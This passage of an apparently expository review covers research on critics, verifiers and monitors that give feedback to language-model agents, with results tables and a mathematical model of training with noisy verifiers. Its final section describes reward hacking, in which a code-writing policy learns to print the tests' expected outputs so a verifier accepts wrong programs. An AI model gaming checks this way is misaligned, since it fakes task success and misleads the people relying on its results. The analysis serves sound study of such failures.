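In these trials the critic did little more than warn that something might be wrong. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested written critiques of finished answers. A strong model answered a question, a weaker model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. The idea is that a weak model may identify a missing condition or an unchecked case even when it couldn't solve the problem.

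Qwen3-1.7B solved 40% of 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, but its critiques raised the larger Qwen3-8B's score from 43 problems (71.7%) to 45 (75.0%). A gain that small could easily be chance. With a different pair of models, critiques raised accuracy from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

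Revision uses extra computation, and the study only partly controls for it. The unaided model produced the same number of answers as the revision process, but each revised answer took two calls to the strong model. A fairer comparison gives the unaided model twice as many attempts. In the table, a question counts as solved if any of the answers is right.

| Test | 8 revised answers | 8 unaided answers | 16 unaided answers |
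|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 88.1% | 75.5% | 77.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 86.4% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| AIME | 85.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |

When both methods get the same number of calls, critiques still improve results on IFEval at every budget Jin and colleagues tried. On GPQA they do better only at the largest budget, and on AIME they never do. This comparison puts the critic at somewhat of a disadvantage, because counting any right answer as a success favours the method that produces more answers. It also hides disruptions, since a critique that spoils one answer doesn't lower the score if another answer is right.

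The study has no condition in which the strong model revises without a critique. This matters most for IFEval, where the model could catch a missed requirement just by rereading the instructions. Jin and colleagues did test deliberately poor critiques, using, where available, ones that had turned a right answer wrong. With 16 answers, the model scored 88.0% on IFEval with poor critiques, compared with 77.8% without revision and 90.9% with critiques chosen because they had repaired an answer. So most of the IFEval gain didn't depend on good criticism. The quality of the critique mattered more on GPQA, where the model scored 83.3% with poor critiques, slightly below the 83.8% it scored without revision, and 92.4% with good ones.

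Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to improve without the critic. The strong model wrote several answers to each training question and revised them after reading the weak model's critiques. A filter kept a critique if the revised answer was correct and the critique looked relevant. For each critique kept, the researchers used a method called distillation, which trained the model to bring its predictions without the critique closer to those it made with the critique in view.

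Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval and from 38.2% to 42.7% on 121 held-out science questions. The higher scores come from the best checkpoints, which were selected on the same questions used to score them. The IFEval gain lasted to the end of training, but the final checkpoint scored 39.3% on the science questions.

The filter also weakens the claim that a weak critic supplied the supervision. It selected critiques using correct answers, and it could keep a critique of an answer that was already right. Without a comparison model trained on the same correct answers but no critiques, the experiment can't show how much the critic contributed. It does show that some of the benefit of a revision can remain after the critic is removed.

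### Training a critic on what happens next

The strongest results in favour of critics come from critics trained on whether the agent succeeds. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, stopped an agent partway through a task and had a critic write 16 pieces of advice. The agent then continued from that point once with each piece. Training made the critic more likely to give the kinds of advice that had led to success, and left the agent unchanged.

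The critic was tested on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require facts from several passages. Agents could ask the critic for advice up to three times. It had four billion parameters and had been trained only with the first agent in the table.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B critic | Untrained Kimi K3 critic | Trained Qwen3-4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 23.3% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
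| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 34.8% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 34.4% | 30.2% | 51.0% |

Kimi K3's score fell 8.4 points when a second copy of the model advised it, but rose 12.4 points when the adviser was a far smaller critic with the right training. The trained and untrained small critics were the same size and worked under the same rules, so extra computation can't explain the difference in their results. Doing the task well and giving advice that another model can use are evidently different skills.

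The gains were smaller when agents had to search Wikipedia instead of a supplied set of passages. Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, improved by only 0.8 points. The critic's value also depended on the agent it had trained with. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained the Qwen3-4B agent itself, it reached 49.7% without a critic. Adding the old critic raised the score by 2.0 points, while a new critic trained with the improved agent raised it by 13.9 points.

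A critic's advice could seriously hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks. In a simulation of airline customer service, Qwen3.8-27B completed 74% of tasks alone and 78% with one of the trained critics. With Agent-RRM, a critic that other researchers had trained on model-written judgments, it completed 49%. This 25-point loss is about as large as MiniMax's on HotPotQA, and it came from a critic that wrote detailed comments.

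Several other trials also found that training the critic helps. For example, *RefCritic* (2025), which rewards critics when their comments lead to correct revisions, reports gains of 6.8 and 7.2 points on the AIME problems from 2025. That set has 30 problems, so each gain amounts to about two problems.

*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The critics read a coding agent's work every 5 or 10 steps and gave only general guidance, such as telling the agent to stop repeating a failed command. They first learned to imitate Claude Opus 4.6, and some then learned from comparisons between better and worse advice. The best of the trained critics raised the success rates of six agents by 5.6 to 16.0 points. Each run with a critic began with the same steps as the run without one, to reduce noise.

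Again, the critic helped only after training. GPT-OSS-120B solved 20.4% of the tasks alone, 16.8% with an untrained critic and 34.8% with the trained version of the same critic. Gandhi and colleagues found that an untrained critic twice the size followed the required format less than half the time, and that nearly all its objections were demands for more testing.

Some features of the trial favour the critics. For each critic, the published figures use whichever of the two schedules did better on the test tasks. The critic also reminded agents near the step limit to submit their work, and agents without a critic got no such reminder. The reminder probably helped GLM-4.7-Flash a lot, since that model submitted a patch in only 36% of its runs without a critic and in 83% with the best critic. The reminder can't explain the result for GPT-OSS-120B, which submitted in 95% of runs without a critic.

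A very strong critic can also solve the task itself. Claude Opus 4.6 raised Qwen3-32B's score from 8.8% to 26.8% with general guidance, and to 40.6% when it could suggest specific code. With specific suggestions allowed, the agent copied more than 30% of its final patch directly from the critic in 23 of 50 tasks examined. A developer who can afford that critic should compare the result with what the critic achieves alone.

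### Checking the critique before the agent sees it

A critic can help without special training if something filters its mistakes. In *Opera*, Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol as a critic of coding agents. The critic could stay silent and could have only one objection open at a time. A separate call to the same model rejected objections that lacked evidence or weren't necessary. The table shows results for an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B.

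| Benchmark | No critic | Critic without the filter | Critic with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 65.9% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (100 tasks) | 75.3% | 78.3% | 79.3% |
| DeepSWE | 32.4% | 36.9% | 41.3% |

The filter accounted for about two thirds of the gain on Terminal-Bench and half of it on DeepSWE. The version without the filter also lacked a check that a problem had been fixed before the critic dropped it, so the rejected objections may not explain the whole difference. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains are close in size to the variation between runs.

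Mei and colleagues also let models act as their own critics within this system. Qwen3.8-27B gained 6.2 points on DeepSWE this way. The comparison doesn't control for computation, so some of the gain might have come from giving the agent more attempts.

Their training experiment complements Jin and colleagues' distillation. They fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter agent on its own runs, recorded while a stronger model guided it as a critic. The agent's success rate on unseen projects without the critic rose from 28.7% to 38.9%. Training on the stronger model's own runs raised that rate about as much, to 39.5%, but lowered the agent's score on Terminal-Bench from 23.6% to 7.9%. After training on the guided runs, the Terminal-Bench score was 25.8%. The critic let the agent learn from a better model while still working in its own way.

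### Why the trials disagree

The closest comparison between the negative and positive results is on ALFWorld. Vasudev and colleagues' warnings raised Qwen-3-8B by 2.8 points at best. Polezhaev and colleagues' trained critic raised Qwen3-4B from 23.8% to 49.7%, although the untrained version lowered it to 20.2%. The set-ups differ in many ways, but the content of the messages probably explains much of the gap. A warning that failure is likely prompts the agent to change something without identifying what, so an agent that was right is about as likely to act on it as one that was wrong.

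Failure rates also explain part of the disagreement. Gandhi and colleagues' agents failed between 78% and 97% of their tasks unaided, so they had few successes for a critic to disrupt. The GPT-5.5 coding agent described earlier failed only 18.6% of tasks on the same benchmark, and a critic that disrupted as many of its successes could easily do net harm. But a high failure rate isn't enough to make critique safe, since Qwen failed 81% of GAIA tasks and still scored lower in all four conditions.

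A critic can also be right about an error and still interrupt unnecessarily, because the agent may fix the error itself. *When to Intervene?* examined 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites, and found that the agents fixed 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. For three agents working on the same set of desktop tasks, the share of errors they fixed themselves ranged from 46% to 66%. A critic that flagged all 1,403 errors would be perfectly accurate as a detector, but about half of its interruptions would be unnecessary.

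The same problem appears in robotics. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates alarms by the total cost of completing a task, including the cost of resetting the robot. With one monitor, set to a nominal 5% operating point, the cost per completed task was higher than with no intervention at all. An alarm can come too late for any repair to work, or stop a robot that was about to succeed.

The timing of the same critic's advice can matter a great deal. In one of Polezhaev and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B solved 17.8% of questions when the advice arrived at step 3 and 30.9% when it arrived at step 4. Letting the agent decide when to ask removes the need to choose a step, but a well-chosen fixed step worked better in some of their tests.

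Mei and colleagues found that stronger models turned more failures into successes after a critique, but also failed more tasks that they would have completed without one. The researchers suggest that these models follow feedback more readily, whether or not it is right. If so, *r* and *h* may both rise as agents improve.

Some monitors aim instead to save computation by stopping runs that are likely to fail. *Learn then Bet* (2026) trained one with an explicit limit on false alarms and tested it on a small coding agent. The monitor cut token use by 34% and raised the share of outputs that were correct from 18.3% to 21.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 13.6%. That may be worthwhile when computation is expensive, but a higher share of correct outputs doesn't mean that the agent solved more tasks, because a false alarm can stop a run that would have succeeded.

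## Experiments that change what the critic sees or how it errs

Testing an agent with and without a critic can show that the critic helped, but not why, because the critic adds several things at once: extra computation, a prompt to reconsider, and comments that may be right or wrong. Researchers can separate these effects by keeping the agent and its tasks fixed and changing one property of the critique. If the results then differ by more than chance would explain, that property is the likely cause.

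### A critic that lacks the requirements

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) uses one case to illustrate errors that don't show in the answer alone. A user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system that answers from retrieved passages replied that the passages didn't give the cost. A critic that read only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the critic also received the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

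They then tested what happens when a model acts on reports from a critic that lacks such material. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, had written a total of 1,080 answers to prompts from IFEval, where a program can check whether an answer meets each constraint in the instruction. The models revised their own answers under several conditions. The critic read only the answer in one condition and both the answer and the instruction in another. For comparison, some revisions used the program's list of unmet constraints, and others followed only a request to revise. The program then checked the new answers.

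Kumar and colleagues repeated the test with Llama on 300 questions from HaluEval, which supplies a text containing each answer, and on 300 arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The uninformed critic received the HaluEval question without the supporting text and the arithmetic solution without the problem.

| | IFEval: constraints met | HaluEval: answers correct | GSM8K: solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
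| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Critic without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Critic with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| True report of errors | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the models fixed 90 constraints and broke 331 when given the uninformed critic's reports. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The recovery rate *r* was a little over a third in both conditions, but the disruption rate *h* was about 4% without the reports and about 24% with them. By the threshold formula, revision without a report helps when more than about 10% of constraints are unmet, while revision with this critic's reports helps only when more than about 41% are. In this experiment 16% were unmet, so revision helped without the reports and did harm with them.

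The critic had wrongly objected to 185 of the 331 constraints that the models broke. It hadn't mentioned the other 146, which the models broke while changing something else. Counting false objections therefore understates the damage they do.

The other two tests give weaker evidence against the uninformed critic. On HaluEval, the model lost 3.7 points with the critic's reports and 3.0 when told only to revise, so the reports may have done no extra harm. In arithmetic, the model did by far the worst when told only to revise, spoiling 69 of its 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can recheck a constraint by rereading the instruction but has nothing new to consult when it rechecks a finished solution. The number of revisions may also matter, because the bare request to revise applied to every solution, whereas the model left a solution alone if the critic found no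 fault in it.

The last row of the table is an upper bound. On HaluEval and GSM8K, the true report was given only for wrong answers, so it couldn't turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Repeated rounds and hidden rules

More rounds of bad critique did more damage. On a subset of 300 IFEval responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round with the uninformed critic, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. When the same critic could see the instruction, it raised the share by 4.8, 2.5 and 0.2 points over the three rounds. Simply telling the models to revise brought the share to 89.9%.

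The informed critic was about three points ahead of the bare request to look again after three rounds, but slightly behind it after one. Across all 1,080 responses, however, it led by 1.3 points after one round. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that an uninformed critic does harm on this task, but little evidence that an informed one works better than asking the model to look again.

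Developers are more likely to show a critic the user's message without the system prompt, which sets further rules, than to hide the whole request. Kumar and colleagues imitated this mistake by removing the constraints from each request before the critic saw it. The share of constraints met fell by 8.0 points, and two repeat runs gave losses of 8.0 and 8.4. They describe this as nearly the same damage as hiding the whole instruction, although that caused a 12-point loss on the same responses, which makes this loss about a third smaller. Removing only the constraints still gave a result about 14 points worse than giving no report.

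All these tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the critic. When Kumar and colleagues replaced it with Claude Haiku 4.5, the uninformed critic again lowered the score on all three tests, by 9.2, 7.3 and 3.7 points. But the informed Claude critic raised the scores by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points. On HaluEval and GSM8K, those gains were far larger than with Gemini, and larger than with the true report. The harm from missing information was similar for both critics, but the benefit of having it depended on the model.

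Both the hidden-rules test and the Claude test were exploratory. For the main experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable claims in advance. They tested 81, of which 32 met the numerical bar they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. They correctly predicted that the uninformed critic would do net harm on IFEval and that the harm would grow with each round. They also predicted that it would do at least 5 points worse than the bare request on HaluEval, but it didn't. Most of the numerical predictions they drew from cybernetics, the theory of control systems, failed too. Because they recorded their predictions in advance, it is less likely that they picked out the IFEval result afterward, but the results give little support to the theory. Readers can't check the record independently, because the claims were in a private repository with no outside timestamp.

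### What should a critic see?

Using a better model doesn't make up for missing evidence. Kumar and colleagues asked three critics whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims a critic flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 50%. The critics scored between 56.5% and 58.7% when they couldn't see the documents, and between 77.5% and 79.5% when they could. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive critic, did far worse without the documents than the cheapest did with them, despite costing 10 to 17 times as much.

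Giving the critic the wrong source can be worse than giving it none. When the critic received the source for a different question, it raised 20.9 false objections per correct answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source and 7.5 when it had the right one.

A reference answer can also mislead a critic. Kumar and colleagues gave a critic news summaries to check along with the original articles, and it flagged 31% of correct sentences as errors. When they added a good human-written summary, it flagged 70%. They suggest that the critic treated anything missing from the human summary as unsupported, even if it was in the article. But on questions with a single right answer, giving the critic that answer improved its judgments.

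A critic can get the evidence it needs from a small part of the source. In a test on 166 answers, the critic found 93% of marked errors with the whole source and 91% with only the three sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text. It raised slightly more false objections with the shorter version.

Asking the critic to cite evidence is an easy way to reduce false objections. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required a citation for each objection, false objections fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer, and the critic still found almost as many errors. They had predicted a larger drop, and the sample included only 33 correct answers. They measured only the critic's reports, so the test doesn't show whether citations improve the revised answers.

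Two other remedies did go through a full round of revision. Telling the critic to judge whether each constraint was met, instead of whether the answer was good, lowered its false-alarm rate on satisfied constraints from 55% to 41%, but the final answers did not improve. Acting only on the uninformed critic's most serious objection cut the loss from 10.1 points to 3.8, which is still worse than leaving the answers unrevised.

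### Reading the transcript or checking the result

In these tests, a developer could have given the critic the missing material as text. For other tasks, the evidence doesn't exist until someone tries out the work. For example, a critic can read every line of a new web page and still be unable to predict whether more visitors will sign up.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, gave an agent six chances to improve a sign-up page. A simulation counted how many visitors signed up, based on features such as the length of the text and the number of steps. After each change, one of three evaluators decided whether to keep it:

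- The first relied on the agent's own report.
- The second was a stronger model that read the agent's summary, the full files and the changes.
- The third checked the simulated sign-ups and accepted only increases.

The agent, its tools and the task were the same each time.

The agent described all 54 of its changes as improvements, but 56% of them failed to raise sign-ups. Park and Choi's percentages imply that the stronger model accepted 4 of the 10 unhelpful changes it judged and 5 of the 8 helpful ones. These counts are too small to show that the model did better than guessing. It accepted one change that added a banner and a list of benefits, which it considered clean and easy to use, but sign-ups fell by 23.

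The page started with an average of 33 sign-ups. Under self-report, the average peaked at 95 and then fell to 77, because the evaluator kept accepting changes that made the page worse. With the stronger model, it peaked at 100 and ended at 87. With the result-checking evaluator, it reached 113 and stayed there. That evaluator could never accept a harmful change, because it judged changes by the same measure that defined harm.

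A second task provides better evidence about the cause. Success meant meeting five written requirements, such as including an email field, which the evaluator could check by reading the files. The same strong model made no mistakes. It could evidently judge a change when it knew what counted as success, so its trouble with the first task probably came from not knowing how visitors would respond. But the tasks also differed in how unhelpful changes affected the score. On the second task they left it unchanged, while those the model accepted on the first task lowered it.

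Park and Choi also tested whether the agent had benefited from seeing the sign-up figures. When the result-checking evaluator reported only whether a change had been accepted, the page still reached 110 sign-ups. Most of the advantage apparently came from undoing bad changes.

Each condition had only three runs. Checking results is also only as reliable as the measure used, and here the simulation determined which changes counted as good. For example, it rewarded the agent for removing the email-verification step. The strong model's critique had been that this would only add unverified sign-ups, a reasonable concern for a real business.

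### Random errors and errors in one direction

If a system keeps a change only when the measured result improves, bad advice can't undo earlier progress, but it can still waste the remaining attempts. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Critic Can Hurt*, studied the extent of this waste in automated machine learning, where a program searches for a good way to build a predictive model.

For each dataset, the program could choose from 96 pipelines, each combining a type of model, its settings and a way of preparing the data. It tried eight and kept the one with the best validation score. Without a critic, it picked at random. With a critic, Llama-3.1-8B read the scores so far and named the next pipeline. The model assessed the results and made the choice in a single call, so the experiment can't show which part was at fault.

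The critic did worse than random search on seven of eight datasets, measured by the AUROC of the predictive models that the search produced. The typical loss was about 0.03. On Adult, the worst dataset, the average fell from 0.93 with random search to 0.68 with the critic, a loss of 0.245. The possible gains were much smaller, because eight random picks usually included a pipeline close to the best. A reference strategy with good guidance beat random search by at most about 0.005.

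To find out which errors matter, Du and colleagues replaced a set share of this reference strategy's choices. When they replaced every choice with a random one, the loss was at most 0.005. When they used the worst pipeline not yet tried instead, the loss was between 0.019 and 0.093. On three of the nine datasets, the loss did not exceed 0.01 until 60% of the choices were the worst available. On the other six, it took 90% or more.

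The search keeps its best result, which explains both findings. A poor pipeline can't replace a better one already found, so it only uses up one of the eight attempts. A random choice, which is what the search would have made without a critic, still has a chance of finding something better, while a choice that consistently favors weak pipelines has almost none.

It also explains why the search can still work despite so much bad guidance. On these datasets, the reference strategy needed only one to three good rounds to get close to the best pipeline. An eight-round search can therefore waste five to seven rounds, or roughly 63% to 88%.

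Random errors did little harm partly because of the design. Replacing every guided choice with a random one turns the reference strategy into random search, so random errors can remove at most the gain from guidance, which was about 0.005. In a harder search, where good guidance helped more, random errors would also do more harm.

In one run on Adult, the first pipeline scored 0.930. In every later round, the critic praised that type of model but then proposed something worse, ending with a pipeline that scored 0.651. The search kept the first result, so the seven rounds of bad advice wasted attempts but did almost no damage to the outcome. A search that ends near 0.68 must therefore never have tried a strong pipeline.

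Most revision loops lack this protection. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the revised answer replaced the original even if it was worse, so a single false objection could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A coding agent that replaces its patch after a review takes the same risk, unless it keeps the old version and can reliably compare the two. During training, a policy can also learn to exploit a reward model's errors.

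### When does guidance beat random search?

Du and colleagues wrote down a simple model of critic-guided search, which divides the rounds into three types:

- In a share *q* of rounds, the critic is competent, and its choice is as good as the best of *m* random picks.
- In a share *β*, it points the wrong way, and its choice can't improve on the best result so far.
- In the remaining rounds, its choice is no better or worse than random.

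A competent round is then worth *m* random picks, a misdirected round is worth none and any other round is worth one. The average value of a round is

*qm* + (1 − *q* − *β*) = 1 + *q*(*m* − 1) − *β*.

A round of random search is worth exactly one pick, so the critic adds picks on average only if

*q*(*m* − 1) > *β*.

For example, suppose the critic is competent in 30% of rounds, each worth three random picks, and misdirected in another 30%. Then *q*(*m* − 1) is 0.6, which is larger than the 0.3 share of misdirected rounds, and the average round is worth 1.3 random picks.

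A critic can meet the condition and still do worse than random search. Suppose half of all pipelines are good and the rest are useless. A random pick finds a good one 50% of the time. The critic in the example finds one in 87.5% of its competent rounds, half of its random rounds and none of its misdirected ones, for an overall rate of 46%. When good pipelines are common, the second and third picks in a competent round are often redundant, while a misdirected round still loses a good chance of success. The condition is most accurate when improvements are rare.

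Du and colleagues didn't measure *q*, *m* or *β* for any real critic, so a developer can't use the formula to decide whether to switch one on. The formula does show that accuracy alone isn't enough to judge a critic. Two critics that are competent equally often can have opposite effects if one chooses at random the rest of the time and the other keeps favouring the same weak options.

### Do larger critics do less harm?

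Du and colleagues tested seven critics on six of the datasets. The table shows the change in AUROC compared with random search for four of them.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −0.245 | +0.001 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
| Electricity | −0.072 | +0.012 | −0.031 | +0.006 |
| JM1 | −0.080 | −0.002 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
| KC1 | −0.028 | −0.001 | −0.023 | 0.000 |
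| Bank-marketing | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.007 | +0.001 |
| Credit-g | +0.006 | −0.012 | +0.006 | −0.001 |

The bigger models had no very large losses, but size doesn't explain the pattern well. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than random search on five of the six datasets. A newer eight-billion-parameter Ministral model, the same size as the worst critic in the table, never lost more than 0.012.

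Many of the smaller differences may be noise. The 14-billion-parameter model's gain on Electricity is more than twice the reference strategy's, probably because the eight random searches in this comparison did worse than usual. The researchers also chose the six datasets partly because the older Llama model had done badly on them, so the table can't show how often critics do harm in general.

The size of the harm also depended heavily on the set-up. With 250 pipelines and 20 rounds, the older Llama critic produced a gain of 0.0003 on Adult instead of a loss. In an appendix run with ten rounds instead of eight, the loss was only 0.0002. The same critic made no clear difference to credit scoring or text classification, and helped slightly with forecasting and document retrieval. So the loss of 0.245 shows how badly critic-guided search can go wrong, but it's a poor guide to what a developer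 should expect.

### Gating the critic

A validation gate overrides the critic when its advice isn't working. In the simplest version Du and colleagues tested, if the latest pipeline hadn't beaten the best so far, the system ignored the critic and chose the next pipeline at random.

Across six datasets, the critic averaged 0.0054 below random search on its own and 0.0005 above it with the simple gate. The researchers also trained a detector to recognise harmful advice. It distinguished harmful steps from harmless ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.98, but in the search it averaged 0.0002 below random search, no better than the simple gate.

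The gate removed the harm mostly by returning to random search. It can't recover the attempts already wasted on the critic's advice, and it showed no clear advantage over having no critic, so leaving the critic out of these tasks would have saved the cost of running it with about the same results. A gate makes more sense when good advice would help a lot and developers don't know in advance whether the critic can give it.

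Better prompting helped less reliably. On the Adult dataset, asking the critic to reason step by step reduced its loss from 0.278 to 0.041, but the critic still did worse than random search on three of four datasets. Generating five responses per round and combining them cost five times as much and gave a larger loss on Adult, 0.071.

Trying several pipelines in each round reduced the harm from a deliberately misleading critic. This critic caused a loss of more than 0.002 on nine of twelve datasets when the search followed one suggestion at a time, but on only one when the search tried several candidates in parallel and kept the best. That fits the explanation for the harm, because a bad suggestion uses up only part of a round when several are tried at once.

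### Reflections forced into a rigid format

The format of a critique can also affect how the agent uses it. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) compared two ways for Qwen3-8B to reflect on its mistakes. The model answered questions from HotPotQA, was told whether each answer was wrong, and wrote a reflection before trying again. In one condition, it reflected in ordinary prose. In the other, software blocked any text that didn't fit a fixed form, so the model had to choose one of five error types and write a rule for correcting it.

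Accuracy was 50% with free reflections and 38% with the fixed form. The form turned 23 successes into failures and 11 failures into successes, a difference that chance would produce about 6% of the time. In 96 of 100 cases, the model's first diagnosis was "formatting mismatch", the label for an answer that is right but badly presented. On 58 questions, it made the same diagnosis in every attempt.

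Zhou argues that following the form used up capacity the model needed for reasoning. The evidence is that the model wrote about 40% more on the questions it got wrong only with the form. But the model may have written more because those questions took more attempts.

Many of the formatting diagnoses may have been correct. The grading program required an exact match, and on one question it rejected "Three" because the expected answer was "three centuries". With free reflections, the model correctly identified its wording as the problem but gave the same answer again. With the fixed form, it wrote a rule specifying the exact words and got the question right. A different grading method could therefore have changed the result.

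The comparison has two other weaknesses. Zhou chose 55 of the 100 questions because the model had failed them at least once and then solved them with free reflections. If the 50% comes from those same runs, the selection favours free reflections. The fixed-form condition also told the model to name only the first error in its reasoning, so the two conditions differed in more than format. Zhou suggests dropping the fixed form when the model keeps repeating a diagnosis, but didn't test this.

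Kumar and colleagues' experiments suggest that a critique's accuracy matters more than its format. When their informed critic could only name the constraints it thought were unmet, the models met 85% of constraints after revision, compared with 88% when it wrote freely. But the checking program's report was just as rigid, and it gave the best result. In a follow-up on 300 responses, the critic wrongly objected to 61% of satisfied constraints when it was limited to naming constraints and 52% when it wrote freely, compared with 1% for the program.

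A score with no explanation was less useful than either free-form comments or no report from the critic. A low score indicates that something should change, but not what. When the critic gave only a score from 1 to 5, revision raised the share of constraints met by 3.6 points, compared with 5.9 points when the models were told only to revise.

After three rounds with the checking program's list, the models still missed about 7% of the constraints. The program had identified every remaining fault, so these failures came from the models' revisions. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) also uses complete and accurate reports to study the reviser separately from the critic.

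The best critique for one model may also be wrong for another, as Vasudev and colleagues found when they gave more detailed comments to interrupted agents. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) tested this on writing tasks by changing the critic and the reviser one at a time. A larger critic didn't always help a given reviser more, and sometimes the reviser followed its comments less faithfully. The same critique also helped some revisers more than others. Testing the critic's comments alone may therefore not show whether they will help the agent that uses them.

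## Mathematical models of learning from a flawed evaluator

Researchers have modeled mathematically how much harm flawed scores do in training, and their results depend heavily on the kind of flaw they assume.

### How a score changes a policy

In a common training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to the same question, and a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

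For example, if the verifier accepts two of eight answers, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The accepted answers get a training signal of +1.73 and the rejected ones get −0.58. If the verifier accepts all eight or none of them, every signal is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. An answer's training signal therefore depends on how its reward compares with the rewards of other answers to the same question.

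### Random mistakes about right and wrong

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model a verifier that makes mistakes at random. It accepts a fixed share of right answers (the true-acceptance rate) and a fixed share of wrong ones (the false-acceptance rate), regardless of what else the answers contain. The difference between these rates is called *J*:

*J* = true-acceptance rate − false-acceptance rate.

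*J* is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that guesses. Because a rejection is an alarm, *J* also equals the true-alarm rate minus the false-alarm rate.

Let *p* be the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly. In the simplest version of the model, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer,

rate of change of *p* = −*η* · (*J*/*σ*) · *p*²(1 − *p*)².

Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. The ratio *J*/*σ* is the average gap between the training signals for right and wrong answers. The last term is largest when the policy is right half the time. It shrinks towards zero when the policy is nearly always right or wrong, because training then has few answers of one kind to compare with the other, and because the same change in the weights moves a probability less when it is near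 0 or 1.

Every factor except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of learning. If *J* is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If it is zero, the policy drifts without improving on average. If it is negative, wrong answers become more common until they dominate.

A verifier can have a positive *J* even when most of the answers it rewards are wrong. Suppose a policy is right 5% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it rewards 45 of the 50 right ones and 285 of the 950 wrong ones, so 86% of the rewarded answers are wrong. *J* is still 0.6, so the model predicts improvement. With an average reward of 0.33, right answers get an average signal of +1.21 and wrong answers get −0.06.

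The improvement would be slow at first. According to the equation, *p* falls about 27 times more slowly when the policy is right 5% of the time than when it is right half the time. A policy that never produces a right answer can't improve, because training has nothing to reinforce.

Verifier errors do more harm in revision than in training, because when an agent is usually right, even a low false-alarm rate can break more answers than revision fixes. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time and revises every answer that the same verifier rejects. The verifier rejects 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and revision fixes half of the rejected wrong answers and breaks half of the rejected right ones. Revision then adds 1.75 percentage points of accuracy and removes 4.75, for a net loss of 3. Training with the same verifier should still help, because *J* is 0.6 regardless of how often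 the agent is right.

### Does noise change where training ends?

In this model, a policy trained with any positive *J* eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier, so the verifier's mistakes only slow it down. Rad and colleagues say that training time grows roughly as 1/*J*, so a *J* of 0.5 would double it. The delay can be larger under their equation, because mistakes also change *σ*. For the policy that starts at 5% correct, a *J* of 0.6 makes the first improvements 3.6 times slower than with a perfect verifier, compared with 1.7 times under the 1/*J* rule.

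For the same reason, a policy can learn at different speeds from two verifiers with equal *J*. Suppose a strict verifier accepts 30% of right answers and no wrong ones, while a lenient one accepts every right answer and 70% of wrong ones. Both have a *J* of 0.3. Under the equation, the policy learns 3.7 times faster from the strict verifier when it is right 5% of the time, and 3.7 times faster from the lenient one when it is right 95% of the time. A verifier that suits a weak policy may therefore be a poor choice later in training.

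The guarantee of full accuracy also assumes unlimited training and no constraint on how far the policy moves. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With this penalty, *p* settles where the effect of the rewards balances the effect of the penalty. A lower positive *J* then leaves the final policy less accurate, however long training continues.

### When *J* changes during training

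The model is most likely to fail when the verifier's mistakes follow a pattern that the policy can learn. Suppose the policy writes programs, and 30% of the wrong ones use the trick of printing the tests' expected outputs. The verifier accepts all of these and rejects every other wrong program, so the false-acceptance rate is still 30% and *J* again starts at 0.6. But the trick earns a reward every time, while correct programs earn one only 90% of the time. Training first removes the other wrong programs. Once all the remaining wrong programs use the trick, the false-acceptance rate is 100% and *J* is −0.1, so the policy gets worse.

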